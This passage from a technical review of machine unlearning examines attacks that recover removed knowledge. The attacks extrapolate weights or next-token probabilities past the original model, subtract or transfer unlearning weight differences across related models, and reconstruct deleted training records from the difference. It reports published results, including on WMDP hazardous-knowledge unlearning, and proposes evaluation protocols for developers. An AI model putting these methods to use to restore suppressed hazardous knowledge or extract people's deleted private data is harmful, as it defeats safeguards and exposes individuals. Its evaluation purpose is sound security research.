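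The best evidence comes from experiments that extrapolated the two models' outputs instead of their weights. Extrapolating past the original model recovered clearly more of the removed text than stopping at the original, at least when the developer had unlearned by retraining.

### Nearby tests on weights and activations

In *Learning from Oblivion*, Jang, Kim and Kim (2025) reversed forgetting in the weights of image classifiers to get better starting points for new tasks, not to recover deleted data. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, then fine-tuned it on smaller and smaller subsets so that it gradually forgot the rest. They extrapolated this sequence of weights backwards, past the original, to predict the weights that two, four or eight times as much data might have produced. They then fine-tuned each predicted network on a different set of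 photographs, CIFAR-10, and measured its accuracy. Fine-tuning from the original weights gave 92.40%.

| Extrapolation rule | Twice the data | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | 92.69% | 92.70% | 92.65% |
| Straight-line fit | 92.70% | 92.40% | 92.13% |
| Exponential fit | 79.58% | 72.70% | 66.54% |
| Learned predictor | 93.00% | 93.27% | 93.55% |

The task vector added about 0.3 points, and longer steps added nothing more. When the original network had trained on only a sixteenth of the data, the task vector gave no gain. The exponential fit lost up to 26 points, so a bad extrapolation rule can badly damage the network. Jang and colleagues trained the learned predictor, a small network, on many earlier forgetting sequences. It needs five successive sets of weights, so an outsider could try something similar only if a developer had published a series of unlearned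 versions.

These results are weak evidence about language models, because fine-tuning on a subset is a mild form of forgetting, and accuracy on new photographs doesn't measure whether the network does any better on the forgotten ones. They show at most that a network can still work after a moderate step past the original model.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) estimated the direction in which unlearning shifts a model's activations, subtracted multiples of it across several consecutive layers, and looked for the multiple that recovered the most. In the middle and later layers, this restored over half of the lost performance on the English forget set. The direction came from English questions but also restored part of the knowledge in other languages, particularly Chinese. Although the search included large multiples, the reported recovery fell short of the original model's performance.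 However, a single direction is much cruder than δ, so scaling δ could give a different result.

### Extrapolating the outputs

In *Breaking the Gold Standard* (listed by NeurIPS as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*), Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) extrapolated the two models' next-token probabilities instead of their weights. They mainly targeted exact unlearning, which most researchers had considered safe from this kind of attack because the retrained model has never seen the forget set.

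Let p_o and p_u be the next-token probabilities of the original and unlearned models, and q the probabilities that would match the removed text. Wu and colleagues imagine fine-tuning the unlearned model on the forget set until it turns back into the original. They assume that this moves its log-probabilities a fraction a of the way towards q:

log p_o = (1 − a) log p_u + a log q,

apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for q, with w = 1/a, gives

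log q = log p_u + w(log p_o − log p_u).

At w = 1, the result is the original model. Higher values exaggerate whatever the original model does differently from the unlearned one.

Suppose that the original model slightly prefers a common word to the true next word of a removed passage:

| Next word | Original | Unlearned | Score at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True word | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30² / 0.05 = 1.80 |
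| Common alternative | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40² / 0.60 = 0.27 |

If the outsider always takes the most probable word, the original model gets this word wrong, while the extrapolated prediction gets it right for any w above about 1.13. The gain comes from cases like this, where the original model had learned the word but not well enough to rank it first.

The same formula can promote nonsense. A word with a probability of one in a million in the original model and one in ten trillion in the unlearned model would score 10, higher than both of the others. Wu and colleagues therefore add a token filter, which allows only words whose probability under the original model is at least γ times that of its top choice. With their default γ of 0.00001, the cut-off in the example is four in a million, which excludes the nonsense word. Values between 0.001 and 0.00001 generally helped. Larger values cancelled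 part of the gain because they also excluded words that the extrapolation would have been right to promote.

To carry out this attack, an outsider needs both models' next-token probabilities and the start of each removed passage. The probabilities can come from running the weights or from a service that reveals them. For the passage openings, Wu and colleagues supplied the first half of each sentence for news and biology text, the question for TOFU, and details such as a name, birth date or visit date for patient notes. Because the attack completes records that the outsider can already begin, it is much less useful to someone who doesn't know whose data the developer removed.

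Wu and colleagues suggest that an outsider could also use probabilities saved before the original model went offline. This would be of limited help, because once the extrapolation produces a word that differs from the saved text, the outsider has no saved probabilities for what comes next.

### How much more text came out

For the main tests, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B on each dataset to make the original models. To make the unlearned models, they started again from the pretrained weights and fine-tuned with a tenth of the data removed. The scores below are the share of removed passages that each approach completed word for word.

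| Removed text | Model | Unlearned | Original | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news | Phi-1.5 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.224 |
| MUSE news | Llama-2-7B | 0.013 | 0.384 | 0.438 |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.070 | 0.120 |
| TOFU | Llama-2-7B | 0.010 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.009 | 0.069 | 0.192 |
| Biology papers | Llama-2-7B | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| Simulated patient notes | – | 0 | 0.140 | 0.210 |

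Extrapolation beat the original model in every row and more than doubled its score in two. For the three benchmarks, the standard deviation over three unlearning runs was below 0.01, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues used w = 2.0 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama-2-7B, the values that worked best on the MUSE news. Choosing w this way may slightly inflate the news scores, but not the TOFU or biology scores.

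The patient notes are the most realistic case and the smallest sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,000 fictional records, 100 of which were in the forget set. The original model completed 14 of those word for word, and the extrapolated model completed 21. Overlap with the true notes, measured by ROUGE-L, rose from 0.320 to 0.457, so many of the other completions probably improved too.

The baseline used only the original model's most probable continuation, so a stronger attack on that model alone might have recovered the same text as extrapolation. The researchers tested this on TOFU with Phi-1.5, using ETHICIST, an existing attack that trains a prompt to draw out memorised text. They gave it half of the retain set to learn from. ETHICIST raised the original model's score only from 0.070 to 0.073, compared with 0.120 for extrapolation. Combining ETHICIST with extrapolation gave 0.153.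 The unlearned model evidently provides information that is hard to get from the original alone.

The gain also appears when the fine-tuning uses LoRA adapters. On TOFU, the score rose from 0.055 to 0.108 for Phi-1.5 and from 0.018 to 0.055 for the much larger Mixtral-8x7B.

These results are weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge than the name WMDP might suggest. The biology papers came from the benchmark's retain corpus, which covers general biology, so the models recovered harmless text. The test also measures recitation, and a model that completes more sentences from a paper may be no better at answering questions about it, let alone at helping someone use it. The models had learned all the removed text in a short fine-tuning run, so knowledge from general training could respond differently.

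### Partly learned text gains the most

The gain depended much more on how well the original model had learned the text than on the size of the forget set, which made little difference. As Wu and colleagues increased the number of passes over the training data, the advantage of extrapolation shrank and the best value of w fell.

Their formula accounts for both. More training brings the original model closer to q, so a and w = 1/a both approach 1. The default settings fit this pattern. Llama-2-7B already completed 38% of the news passages and worked best at w = 1.4, or a = 0.71. Phi-1.5 completed 10% and worked best at w = 2.0, or a = 0.5.

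Extrapolation adds the most risk for text that the original model learned moderately well. A test of the original model could miss this text, since the model fails to produce it without help. Extrapolation adds nothing for passages that the original model already recites perfectly, because there is nothing left to recover.

### Approximate unlearning can weaken the attack

Most developers don't retrain, so the results for approximate unlearning methods matter more to them. Wu and colleagues repeated the extraction with various approximate methods and found that extrapolation worked less well in some cases.

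Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker results mainly to damage. Approximate unlearning had made the models worse in general, which distorted the comparison between the two sets of probabilities. An extreme case shows how this happens. If unlearning has damaged a model so badly that it gives every token the same probability, log p_u is a constant and the formula becomes

log q = w log p_o + constant.

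The ranking of the tokens is then the same as in the original model, so the most probable token never changes. A retrained model is a much better reference because it is competent but hasn't seen the forget set. Its predictions therefore differ from the original's mostly because of that data.

A weak result may also come from a poorly chosen w. Wu and colleagues say w should ideally match the true difference between the two models, so a value that suits a retrained model may not suit an approximately unlearned one. An outsider who tuned w for each unlearned model might recover more.

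Some approximate methods may also resemble retraining more than others. Cheng and Amiri blended retrained models with approximately unlearned ones and found that only NPO connected smoothly to retraining on measures of forgetting. NPO is therefore a sensible method to test first, although a smooth blend doesn't guarantee that extrapolation works. If damage limits the attack, a gentler unlearning method would give outsiders a better reference.

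### From outputs back to weights

The output experiments translate into a prediction about λ if a model's outputs change linearly with its weights. Let ℓ(λ) be the logits of the model θ(λ), the scores it computes for each token before turning them into probabilities. Linearity means that

ℓ(λ) = ℓ_o + λ(ℓ_u − ℓ_o),

where ℓ_o and ℓ_u are the logits of the original and unlearned models. Wu and colleagues' extrapolation can be rearranged in the same way:

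ℓ_u + w(ℓ_o − ℓ_u) = ℓ_o + (1 − w)(ℓ_u − ℓ_o).

The two expressions match when λ = 1 − w. This holds even though one formula uses logits and the other log-probabilities, because the two differ only by a constant at each position, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

| Setting | w | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 0 |

| Retraining, Llama-2-7B | 1.4 | −0.4 |
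| Adapters on TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Retraining, Phi-1.5 | 2.0 | −1 |

*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (Luong and Chen, 2026) uses the same algebra in the opposite direction, to unlearn. The method moves a fine-tuned model's weights halfway back to their values before fine-tuning, briefly trains the model on the retain set, and doubles the resulting change in the predictions to estimate what a retrained model would predict. On TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, the estimate showed a drop of 1.9 nats per token specific to the forget set, compared with a true gap of 2.45. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. Doubling the change gave a fairly good prediction even though the retraining was short and real fine-tuning isn't linear.

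As a side effect, the doubled change also raised the log-probability of the correct tokens by 0.96 nats for authors that the model had never seen. Luong and Chen also cap every extrapolated change at 10 nats, because scaling up a difference scales up its noise. An outsider who extrapolates weights can't build such a cap or a token filter into the weights, but can still filter the finished model's output.

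There is good reason to doubt that λ = −1 would do as well as w = 2. Cheng and Amiri found that scores change little near the original model and then fall quickly past a threshold. If the outputs behave the same way, a step past the original starts in the flat region and may change little. Output extrapolation avoids this because it uses the whole difference between the two endpoints.

Suppose the true word's logit is 2 above its nearest rival's in the original model and 2 below it in the unlearned one. Output extrapolation at w = 2 predicts a lead of 6. But if the lead along the line of weights is 2 − λ − 3λ², which matches both endpoints, it is 0 at λ = −1 and peaks at about 2.08. This pair of models would then leak the word through extrapolated outputs but not through extrapolated weights.

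Conversely, extrapolating the weights could work where extrapolating the outputs fails if the unlearned model is badly damaged. Its predictions would be useless, but a small step from the original weights, away from the unlearned ones, could still lower the forget-set loss, as the first-order analysis of gradient ascent predicts. Researchers have reported a similar reversal for safety training, so extrapolation past an original model probably isn't limited to memorised text.

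If a developer retrains from new random weights, the correspondence fails completely. Output extrapolation still works because it only requires that both models use the same tokens. Wu and colleagues started both fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained weights, so a weight-space version of their experiment would be easy to run.

### Running a sweep below 0

Until someone publishes that experiment, a developer who plans to release δ, or both models, has to run it themselves. It requires no training, because the evaluator only computes θ_o + λδ for a range of negative values of λ and scores each resulting model.

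The multipliers should start close to 0, such as −0.01, −0.03, −0.1 and −0.3, then move to −0.5, −1 and −2. The useful range depends heavily on the method. With MOX at α = 4, the memorisation model lies at −0.25, while a long gradient-ascent run can leave a δ so large that even −0.1 goes too far. The evaluator should compute and test the resulting weights at 32-bit precision, because rounding at lower precision can erase a small multiple of a small change.

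The original model needs room to improve on the forget set, which it often lacks on TOFU. Text that the original model completes correctly a tenth to a third of the time would be more informative. The evaluator can also shorten the prompts, or measure the average log-probability of the true text, which can rise before the model's output changes. Forget quality is not useful at scales below 0, because it is already close to zero at the original model. For hazardous knowledge, the evaluator should test question answering as well as recitation, since one can improve without the other.

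Trying many multipliers and reporting the best will produce a small gain by luck. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the multiplier λ using one half of the forget set and report the score on the other half. This also imitates an outsider who knows a few of the removed facts and uses them to tune the attack.

The earlier controls still apply. Below 0, one more control is important: text of the same form as the forget set that neither model has ever seen. Luong and Chen's 0.96-nat rise on unseen authors shows why. Without this control, an evaluator could mistake a general rise in confidence for recovered knowledge. Comparing the groups of text separates the main possibilities:

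| Forget set | Unseen text of the same form | Retain set and general text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged | Extrapolation adds removed knowledge |
| Rises | Rises | Unchanged or rises | The model has become more confident or better at the format |
| Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | The original is at a peak, as a redirection method may produce |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Collapse |

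Collapse is usually easy to recognise. Perplexity on ordinary text rises sharply, the model repeats itself or produces gibberish, and accuracy on four-option questions falls towards 25%, sometimes because the model gives the same letter every time. Partial collapse is harder to spot if the evaluator looks only at the forget set, so it helps to set a minimum accuracy on a control task in advance. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues required negated models to keep 95% of their accuracy on such a task, and the same rule would work here.

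A collapse at λ = −1 doesn't show that the unlearned model is safe to release. The gain may peak at −0.1 and vanish by −0.2, so the relevant number is the best forget-set score at any multiplier that stays within the limit. There is some reason to expect that models close to the original will be usable even when the unlearning method is destructive. When Ilharco and colleagues blended an original model with one damaged by gradient ascent, the blends kept much more of their accuracy on the control task than the damaged model did, and gave a better trade-off than ordinary negation. They tested only the side towards the unlearned model, but the damage evidently grows with distance from the original.

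The evaluator should then run output extrapolation on the same passages, with w = 1 − λ and the token filter. Anyone who can compute δ from two published models can also run both side by side, with roughly twice the computation per word, so the evaluator should compare the higher of the two scores with the original model's.

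## Applying the difference to related models

Companies usually build several models from one base, such as a chat assistant and an updated release a few months later. An outsider who has δ for one of these models could try it on another. The developer has a reason to try this too, because adding an old δ to a new model might avoid a second round of unlearning. Whether this works depends mostly on how much training the two models share.

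### Fine-tuned descendants

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little and keeps it in the same place in the network, so each entry of δ still matches the right weight in a fine-tuned copy of the original or unlearned model. For δ to work there, the layers it changes must also still do roughly the same job, which is likely after a short fine-tuning run and less certain after a long one. If fine-tuning added tokens to the vocabulary, the first and last matrices have new rows, and whoever applies δ has to match the old rows by token.

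The best direct evidence that δ keeps its effect comes from adding it. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, developed an unlearning method called K-FADE. Each of its steps has the form

δ = η G⁻¹ g,

where g is the gradient of a loss on the forget set and G is the Fisher information on the retain set. A KL penalty leads to the same form, but K-FADE computes the step directly instead of approaching it through many small ones. G is far too large to store for a language model, so the method approximates it in each layer with two much smaller matrices. On the version of TOFU that removes 10% of the authors, a single step on Llama-2-7B gave a forget quality of 0.85, compared with 0.02 for SimNPO.

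For hazardous knowledge, the researchers took eight steps on Zephyr-7B, four with biology papers and four with cybersecurity text. They changed only the feed-forward weights in layers 3 to 6 and compared the result with the public RMU and ELM versions of the same model. The first three columns show accuracy in per cent. The last shows the average KL divergence per token from the original model's predictions on 30,000 everyday instructions.

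| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge | Change on everyday instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 0.029 |

McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model for 200 steps on Wikipedia articles, harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set. Nearly all the lost biology accuracy returned for all three unlearning methods. Wikipedia articles alone were enough to restore the RMU and ELM models, but they were less effective on the K-FADE model.

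The researchers then added each method's δ to the fine-tuned models. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell again, even in models that had just trained on part of the forget set, and K-FADE's δ worked considerably better than the other two. The paper shows these accuracies only as bars in a chart and describes the restored suppression as partial. The procedure suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers and keeps the weights.

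The paper's method section describes the models that received δ as fine-tuned copies of the original, which gives θ_o + τ + δ, where τ is the change from fine-tuning. But the caption of the results chart describes them as fine-tuned copies of the unlearned model. Those copies would already contain δ, so adding it again would give θ_o + τ + 2δ, and the doubled δ could account for some of the suppression. If fine-tuning had reversed a fraction c of δ, the net multiplier on δ would be 2 − c.

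K-FADE's advantage may come from following the gradient of the forget-set answers themselves. Sharma and Trivedi showed by swapping blocks that RMU's changes to three layers suppress knowledge only in combination, so fine-tuning that disturbs just one of these changes may be enough to weaken the whole update.

### From adding to subtracting

If a developer re-applies δ to a fine-tuned model θ_ft and publishes the result, anyone with δ can subtract it to recover θ_ft exactly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that developers re-apply an old update whenever they train their own model further. This saves computation, but one leaked δ is then enough to undo the unlearning in every version that received it.

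If another company fine-tuned the unlearned model instead, subtracting δ leaves θ_o + τ. This probably restores the knowledge more reliably than adding δ suppresses it, because the knowledge is intact in θ_o and a modest τ is unlikely to destroy it. But if the fine-tuning already moved the weights back by a fraction c of δ, subtracting all of δ overshoots the original and gives an extrapolated model at λ = −c, plus the rest of τ. The outsider may prefer to subtract (1 − c)δ, which would stop at the original's position on the line.

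For relatives that never received this particular δ, K-FADE's success gives a reason to expect that subtraction would work, but a weaker one. By the same expansion as for extrapolation, adding s times δ changes the relative's forget-set loss by approximately

s g_t·δ + ½ s² δᵀH_tδ,

where g_t and H_t are the gradient and Hessian at the relative's weights. Only the first term changes sign with s, so if a very small addition raises the loss, an equally small subtraction lowers it. If g_t·δ = 1 and δᵀH_tδ = 4, adding all of δ raises the loss by 3, and subtracting all of it also raises the loss, by 1. Subtracting a quarter of δ would lower it by 0.125. An experimenter who tried only the full amount would see strong suppression in one direction and no recovery in the other.

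Suppressing knowledge is also easier than restoring it. Many kinds of damage push a multiple-choice score towards 25%, but only a fairly specific change brings the correct answers back. McKinney and colleagues found that K-FADE and RMU made Zephyr-7B produce gibberish in reply to some ordinary questions about viruses. A transferred δ might therefore lower a related model's score by damaging it in the same area, even if δ doesn't match whatever blocks the knowledge in a related model that went through its own unlearning. McKinney and colleagues tested only addition, so the effect of subtracting δ from such a model remains a prediction.

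### Siblings and later versions

Sibling models share a pretrained base but were fine-tuned differently. Their weights still correspond, so δ from one can have a similar effect on another if both store the forget-set knowledge in much the same way. This is likely for knowledge inherited from the base, but less likely if each model learned the facts in a separate fine-tuning run. Li and colleagues' test on the Harry Potter books was a transfer between siblings, because the task vector came from a separate copy of Phi-1.5.

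A later version of a base model is also a kind of sibling if it continues the earlier version's training. For the difference to transfer, the two versions need the same architecture and vocabulary, and the extra training must not have rearranged the network too much. Weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning can still work when added to the later version. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) took the difference between the instruction-tuned and base versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1. Without further training, the resulting model reached about 95% of the average performance of Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) moved such differences between Llama 3.0 and 3.1 in both directions, and the resulting models often performed about as well as directly fine-tuned ones.

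These results are good evidence that weights in the two versions still correspond. They are weaker evidence about transferring changes to specific facts, because instruction tuning mainly changes how a model responds, while unlearning a person's details is meant to remove particular answers. The newer base may have learned those answers again from different documents. The average could also be 95% even if the method failed completely on a small set of facts.

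If the developer unlearned the relative separately, subtracting δ leaves δ_r − δ in its weights, where δ_r is the relative's own unlearning change. When the two changes have equal size, the length of the remainder depends only on the cosine similarity between them:

| Cosine similarity of δ and δ_r | Left after subtracting all of δ | Left after subtracting the best multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45% of δ_r | 44% of δ_r |
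| 0.7 | 77% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 126% | 98% |

Subtracting δ multiplied by the cosine similarity brings the weights closest to the relative's original weights. At a similarity of 0.5, subtracting all of δ brings them no closer. Behaviour might still recover before the distance shrinks much, since restoring a single block reversed most of RMU's effect on Zephyr-7B.

For redirection methods, the choice of target could decide the outcome. Take the idealised form of LUNAR's change, ΔW = u vᵀ, where u recognises forget-set inputs and v is the direction of the push. If two siblings recognise the inputs in the same way, subtracting one model's change from the other leaves

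u (v_r − v)ᵀ,

where v_r is the relative's own push. Siblings that decline similar prompts may well have similar directions under LUNAR, and most of the push would then cancel. In its published form, RMU draws each entry of its random target uniformly between 0 and 1, then scales the whole vector. All the entries are positive, so two independent draws still have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Under the same idealisation, subtracting δ would leave a push about 71% as long as before. If a developer reused the same random seed for every model in a family, the push would cancel almost completely. RMU's weight changes don't act linearly, so these predictions need an experiment.

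### Substitute differences

An outsider without δ for the target could try to make a substitute by unlearning other material from a similar model. This could work if unlearning adds much the same suppression regardless of topic. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* used a substitute of this kind in its activation experiment, which recovered over half of the lost English performance on Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on TOFU's authors and then trained it to give replies such as "I don't know" to questions about two of them. Its English forget-set score, an automatic measure of whether an answer means the same as the true one, fell from 93 to about 3. To make a substitute for the activation change from this unlearning, they returned to the model before unlearning and trained it to unlearn different authors from the retain set. They averaged the resulting activation change at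 every layer on questions about those authors. They then subtracted a scaled version of that average in three consecutive layers while the first unlearned model answered questions about the two removed authors.

On Gemma2-9B, the same procedure recovered about 90% of the lost performance. Random directions of the same size helped much less. The procedure also worked on models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO instead of being trained to say "I don't know". On Gemma2-9B, their best English recovery scores were 56% and 69%, respectively. A direction measured on Chinese questions also worked, with a best English score of 68% on Qwen2.5-7B.

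The substitute δ came from questions about other people and could not supply the removed authors' details, so those details must have survived in the unlearned model. The experiment is therefore better evidence of retained knowledge than subtracting the real δ, which restores the original model even if the unlearned model retains nothing.

The experiment is weaker evidence of what an outsider could do, because the researchers had more access than the adversary the paper describes. That adversary can read and change the unlearned model's activations and knows the subject of the removed data, but doesn't have the original answers. The researchers built the auxiliary model from the original model and measured the activation change against the original. An outsider who had the original could simply ask it for the removed knowledge. The researchers also deliberately tuned the strength of the intervention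 on the real forget set to estimate the worst case. A test that matched the stated access would start from the unlearned model, unlearn a few more authors from it, and measure the change between those two models. Another option is to build the auxiliary model from a related public model.

In the same paper, researchers split each activation change into a part common to all questions and a part specific to each one. The common part stayed about the same size through most of the network, while the specific part grew in the later layers. This suggests a limit on substitutes, since a substitute can cancel only the common part. In weight space, subtracting a substitute δ would also push the model past the original on the substitute's own topic, which might cause side effects. A substitute looks less promising if the developer unlearned by negation, because the δ from negation is largely a memorisation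 change for the particular forget set.

### Models with different pretraining

Two models with the same architecture and similar abilities can use their internal units differently. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared two image models of the same design trained on different datasets. Both models grouped the test images in similar ways, but their activations had very low cosine similarity when matched unit by unit. An entry of δ that affects one feature in the first model may therefore affect an unrelated feature in the second.

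Alignment methods try to translate the weight change first. If the second model's matrix is approximately a rotated version of the first's, W₂ ≈ Uᵀ W₁ U, then the same rotation translates the change:

ΔW₂ = Uᵀ ΔW₁ U.

Kawamoto, Endo and Kera learned such a rotation for each layer from 100 labelled images per task in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025). The rotation preserves the size and rank of the weight change, so it also works on adapters.

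Gradient-sign masking discards the task vector entries that are likely to do harm, without rearranging the rest. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, computed the target model's gradient on a few labelled examples and kept only the entries that pointed toward lower loss. They tested the method on two versions of the language model T5, one of which had also been instruction-tuned.

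Son and colleagues start from the fact that each training step changes a weight matrix by a product of an output gradient and an input. They estimate one rotation from the two models' inputs to a layer and another from the gradients at its output, then apply both:

ΔW₂ = R_outᵀ ΔW₁ R_in.

The two rotations can also convert between matrices of different widths. All figures in the table are average accuracies in per cent.

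| Method | Target alone | Task vector added directly | Task vector added with the method | Target fine-tuned on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kawamoto and colleagues: eight image tasks | 51.8 | 51.5 | 71.9 | – |
| Rinaldi and colleagues: five language tasks | 43.5 | 42.1 | 58.5 | 89.4 |
| Son and colleagues: eight image tasks | 62.2 | 54.2 | 80.0 | 92.9 |

Direct addition failed in all three experiments, so an outsider who adds or subtracts an unaligned δ on a differently pretrained model should expect nothing useful. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) proposes another way to translate the update, by matching its effect on each layer's activations. In Son and colleagues' comparison on image tasks, this method reached 68.9%, compared with 70.8% for gradient-sign masking.

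These methods and the two studies of Llama versions all transferred ordinary task vectors. Only McKinney and colleagues transferred the weight difference from unlearning, and they did so between models with the same pretraining. Applying an alignment method to unlearning raises two further problems.

Aligning or masking the difference for a related model requires labelled examples, which for unlearning would be questions from the forget set with their correct answers. An outsider who has some of these could use them for relearning instead, and results differ on which works better. In Kawamoto and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning the target on the same few images gave 72.9%, slightly better than the aligned task vectors. In Rinaldi and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on the same 50 examples per class gave only 42.3%, compared with 58.5% for the masked vector.

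The second problem is that the target model may have nothing to restore. Image models already compute features that help to tell digits or road signs apart, and a translated task vector may only need to make the model use them. If the target model never learned a private person's address, though, the address has to come from δ. A negated task vector might contain it, but a redirection update probably doesn't.

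### A transfer test

An evaluator should choose a source pair whose forget set covers knowledge the target also has. Facts from general training suit tests on later model versions, because developers don't train those versions on TOFU by default. Before any behavioural test, it is worth unlearning the source with one gradient-based method and one redirection method, using two random seeds for each, and computing the cosine between the resulting weight differences.

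The choice of target determines which question the test answers:

| Target | Operation | What a clear effect would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model after harmless fine-tuning | Subtract δ | The reversal survives fine-tuning |
| Sibling or later version, unlearned separately | Subtract δ | The two unlearning changes overlap |
| Relative that still has the knowledge | Add δ | Suppression transfers |
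| The same relative | Subtract δ | Extrapolation transfers |
| Relative that never learned the facts | Subtract δ | δ contains some of the facts |

The multiples of δ should run from about 0.05 to 1.5 in each direction, since curvature can hide a gain at full strength. For a fine-tuned descendant, the evaluator can add the value 1 − c, after measuring how far the fine-tuning moved back along δ. As with extrapolation, one half of the forget set should serve to choose the multiple and the other half to score it. For a relative that went through its own unlearning, the recovered share needs that relative's own reference points:

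R = (a − a_ru) / (a_r − a_ru),

where a is its accuracy after the transfer, a_r its accuracy before its own unlearning and a_ru its accuracy afterwards. Using the source model's scores here would confuse a weaker relative with a failed transfer.

A good control is to shuffle the entries of δ within each weight matrix, which preserves their sizes but destroys their positions. The shuffled δ should go through the same mask with the same labelled examples. This control is essential with gradient-sign masking, because the mask turns any vector, even a random one, into a change that lowers the loss to first order. On image tasks, Rinaldi and colleagues instead applied random signs to a real task vector. Accuracy stayed at 54.5%, the same as for the target alone. This shows that the choice of signs matters, but it doesn't show how much the original vector contributes.

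Applying a δ from unlearning an unrelated topic with the same method helps show whether an effect comes from reversing general suppression or is specific to the forget set. The evaluator also needs to fine-tune the target model on exactly the examples used to align the models and choose the multiple of δ. Scores on harmless material from the same field help distinguish recovery of the removed knowledge from repair of other damage caused by unlearning.

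For the related model that never learned the facts, the baselines are relearning and subtracting the shuffled δ. If subtracting the real δ lets that model answer held-out questions it can't answer after either control, the facts must have come from δ.

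## Reading the deleted data out of the difference

Some outsiders want the deleted records themselves rather than a model that can answer questions about them. The difference δ can expose a record even if the original model could never have reproduced it, because δ depends on how removing that record from the training data changed the weights. In linear regression, this dependence is simple enough to work out by hand.

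### One deleted record in a regression

Linear regression predicts a number y as θ·x, where x is a list of inputs and θ minimises the sum of squared errors over the training records. Let C be the retained data's second-moment matrix, the sum of xxᵀ over all the records that stay. If the developer deletes one record (x, y) and fits the model again, then

Cδ = −(y − θ_o·x) x.

The bracket is a single number, the original model's error on the deleted record, so Cδ is a multiple of the deleted input.

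A line through the origin fitted to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 4) has slope 9/6 = 1.5. Without the last point, the slope is 5/5 = 1, so δ = −0.5. The retained points give C = 1² + 2² = 5, and 5 × (−0.5) = −(4 − 1.5) × 1.

An outsider who knows C and both slopes can compute the product, −2.5, but can't separate it into error and input. Deleting (2, 4.25) or (0.5, 5.75) would have produced the same two slopes. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) solves this by using the intercept. An intercept is the weight on an extra input that equals 1 in every record, so the last entry of Cδ is the error alone, with its sign reversed. Dividing the other entries by it gives the other inputs at their true scale.

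With an intercept, the same three points give the line y = 3 − 0.5x before the deletion and y = x after it, so δ = (1.5, −3). C now has the rows (5, 3) and (3, 2), so Cδ = (−1.5, −1.5). Dividing by the last entry gives (1, 1), so the deleted x was 1. The error was 1.5 and the original line has the value 2.5 at x = 1, so the deleted y was 4. The outsider needed the original model only to find y, since δ and C were enough to find x.

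A real outsider wouldn't have the retained data, so they wouldn't know C. Bertran and colleagues estimated it from public records drawn from the same population and ignored the regularisation term. On income data from a 2018 US census survey, they reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly. They had fully retrained the model after each deletion, so even exact unlearning gave no protection. A standard membership inference attack on a single model of this kind did little better than guessing, so the records were fairly safe before a deletion.

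For other loss functions, Newton's method gives an approximate version of the same equation:

nHδ ≈ g,

where n is the number of retained records, H is their average Hessian and g is the gradient of the deleted record's loss at the original weights. The outsider again estimates H from public data. In a classifier, g also gives away the label. Its entry for each class's bias is the probability that the model gave to that class, minus 1 for the correct class. If the model gave three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the first was correct, the entries are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and only the correct class has a negative one.

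Bertran and colleagues used this to reconstruct recognisable photographs from simple image classifiers. Their reconstructions were less exact for income classification. For support vector machines on transformed inputs, the attack did about as well as picking the public record whose prediction had changed most.

### Matching gradients in neural networks

The regression attack still works after retraining because a regularised linear model has only one best solution. A deep network has many possible solutions, and retraining it in a different random order changes the weights for reasons unrelated to the deleted data. Approximate unlearning starts from the original weights, so it avoids that noise and makes the weight change δ easier to interpret.

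After a single step of gradient ascent on one example, δ is a multiple of that example's gradient. An outsider can guess an input x′, compute the gradient g(x′) that it would produce at the original weights, and adjust the guess to minimise

1 − cos(g(x′), δ) + a·TV(x′).

The cosine compares only directions, so the outsider doesn't need to know the step size. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the constant a sets how strongly the search avoids noisy images.

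In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this to image classifiers without using knowledge of the unlearning method. After a one-step update that removed one image, they recovered pictures with a recognisable main object. After retraining, they could do this only when the private training set held 4, 8 or 16 images. They also deleted 128 images at once and showed five readable reconstructions, which they had hand-picked.

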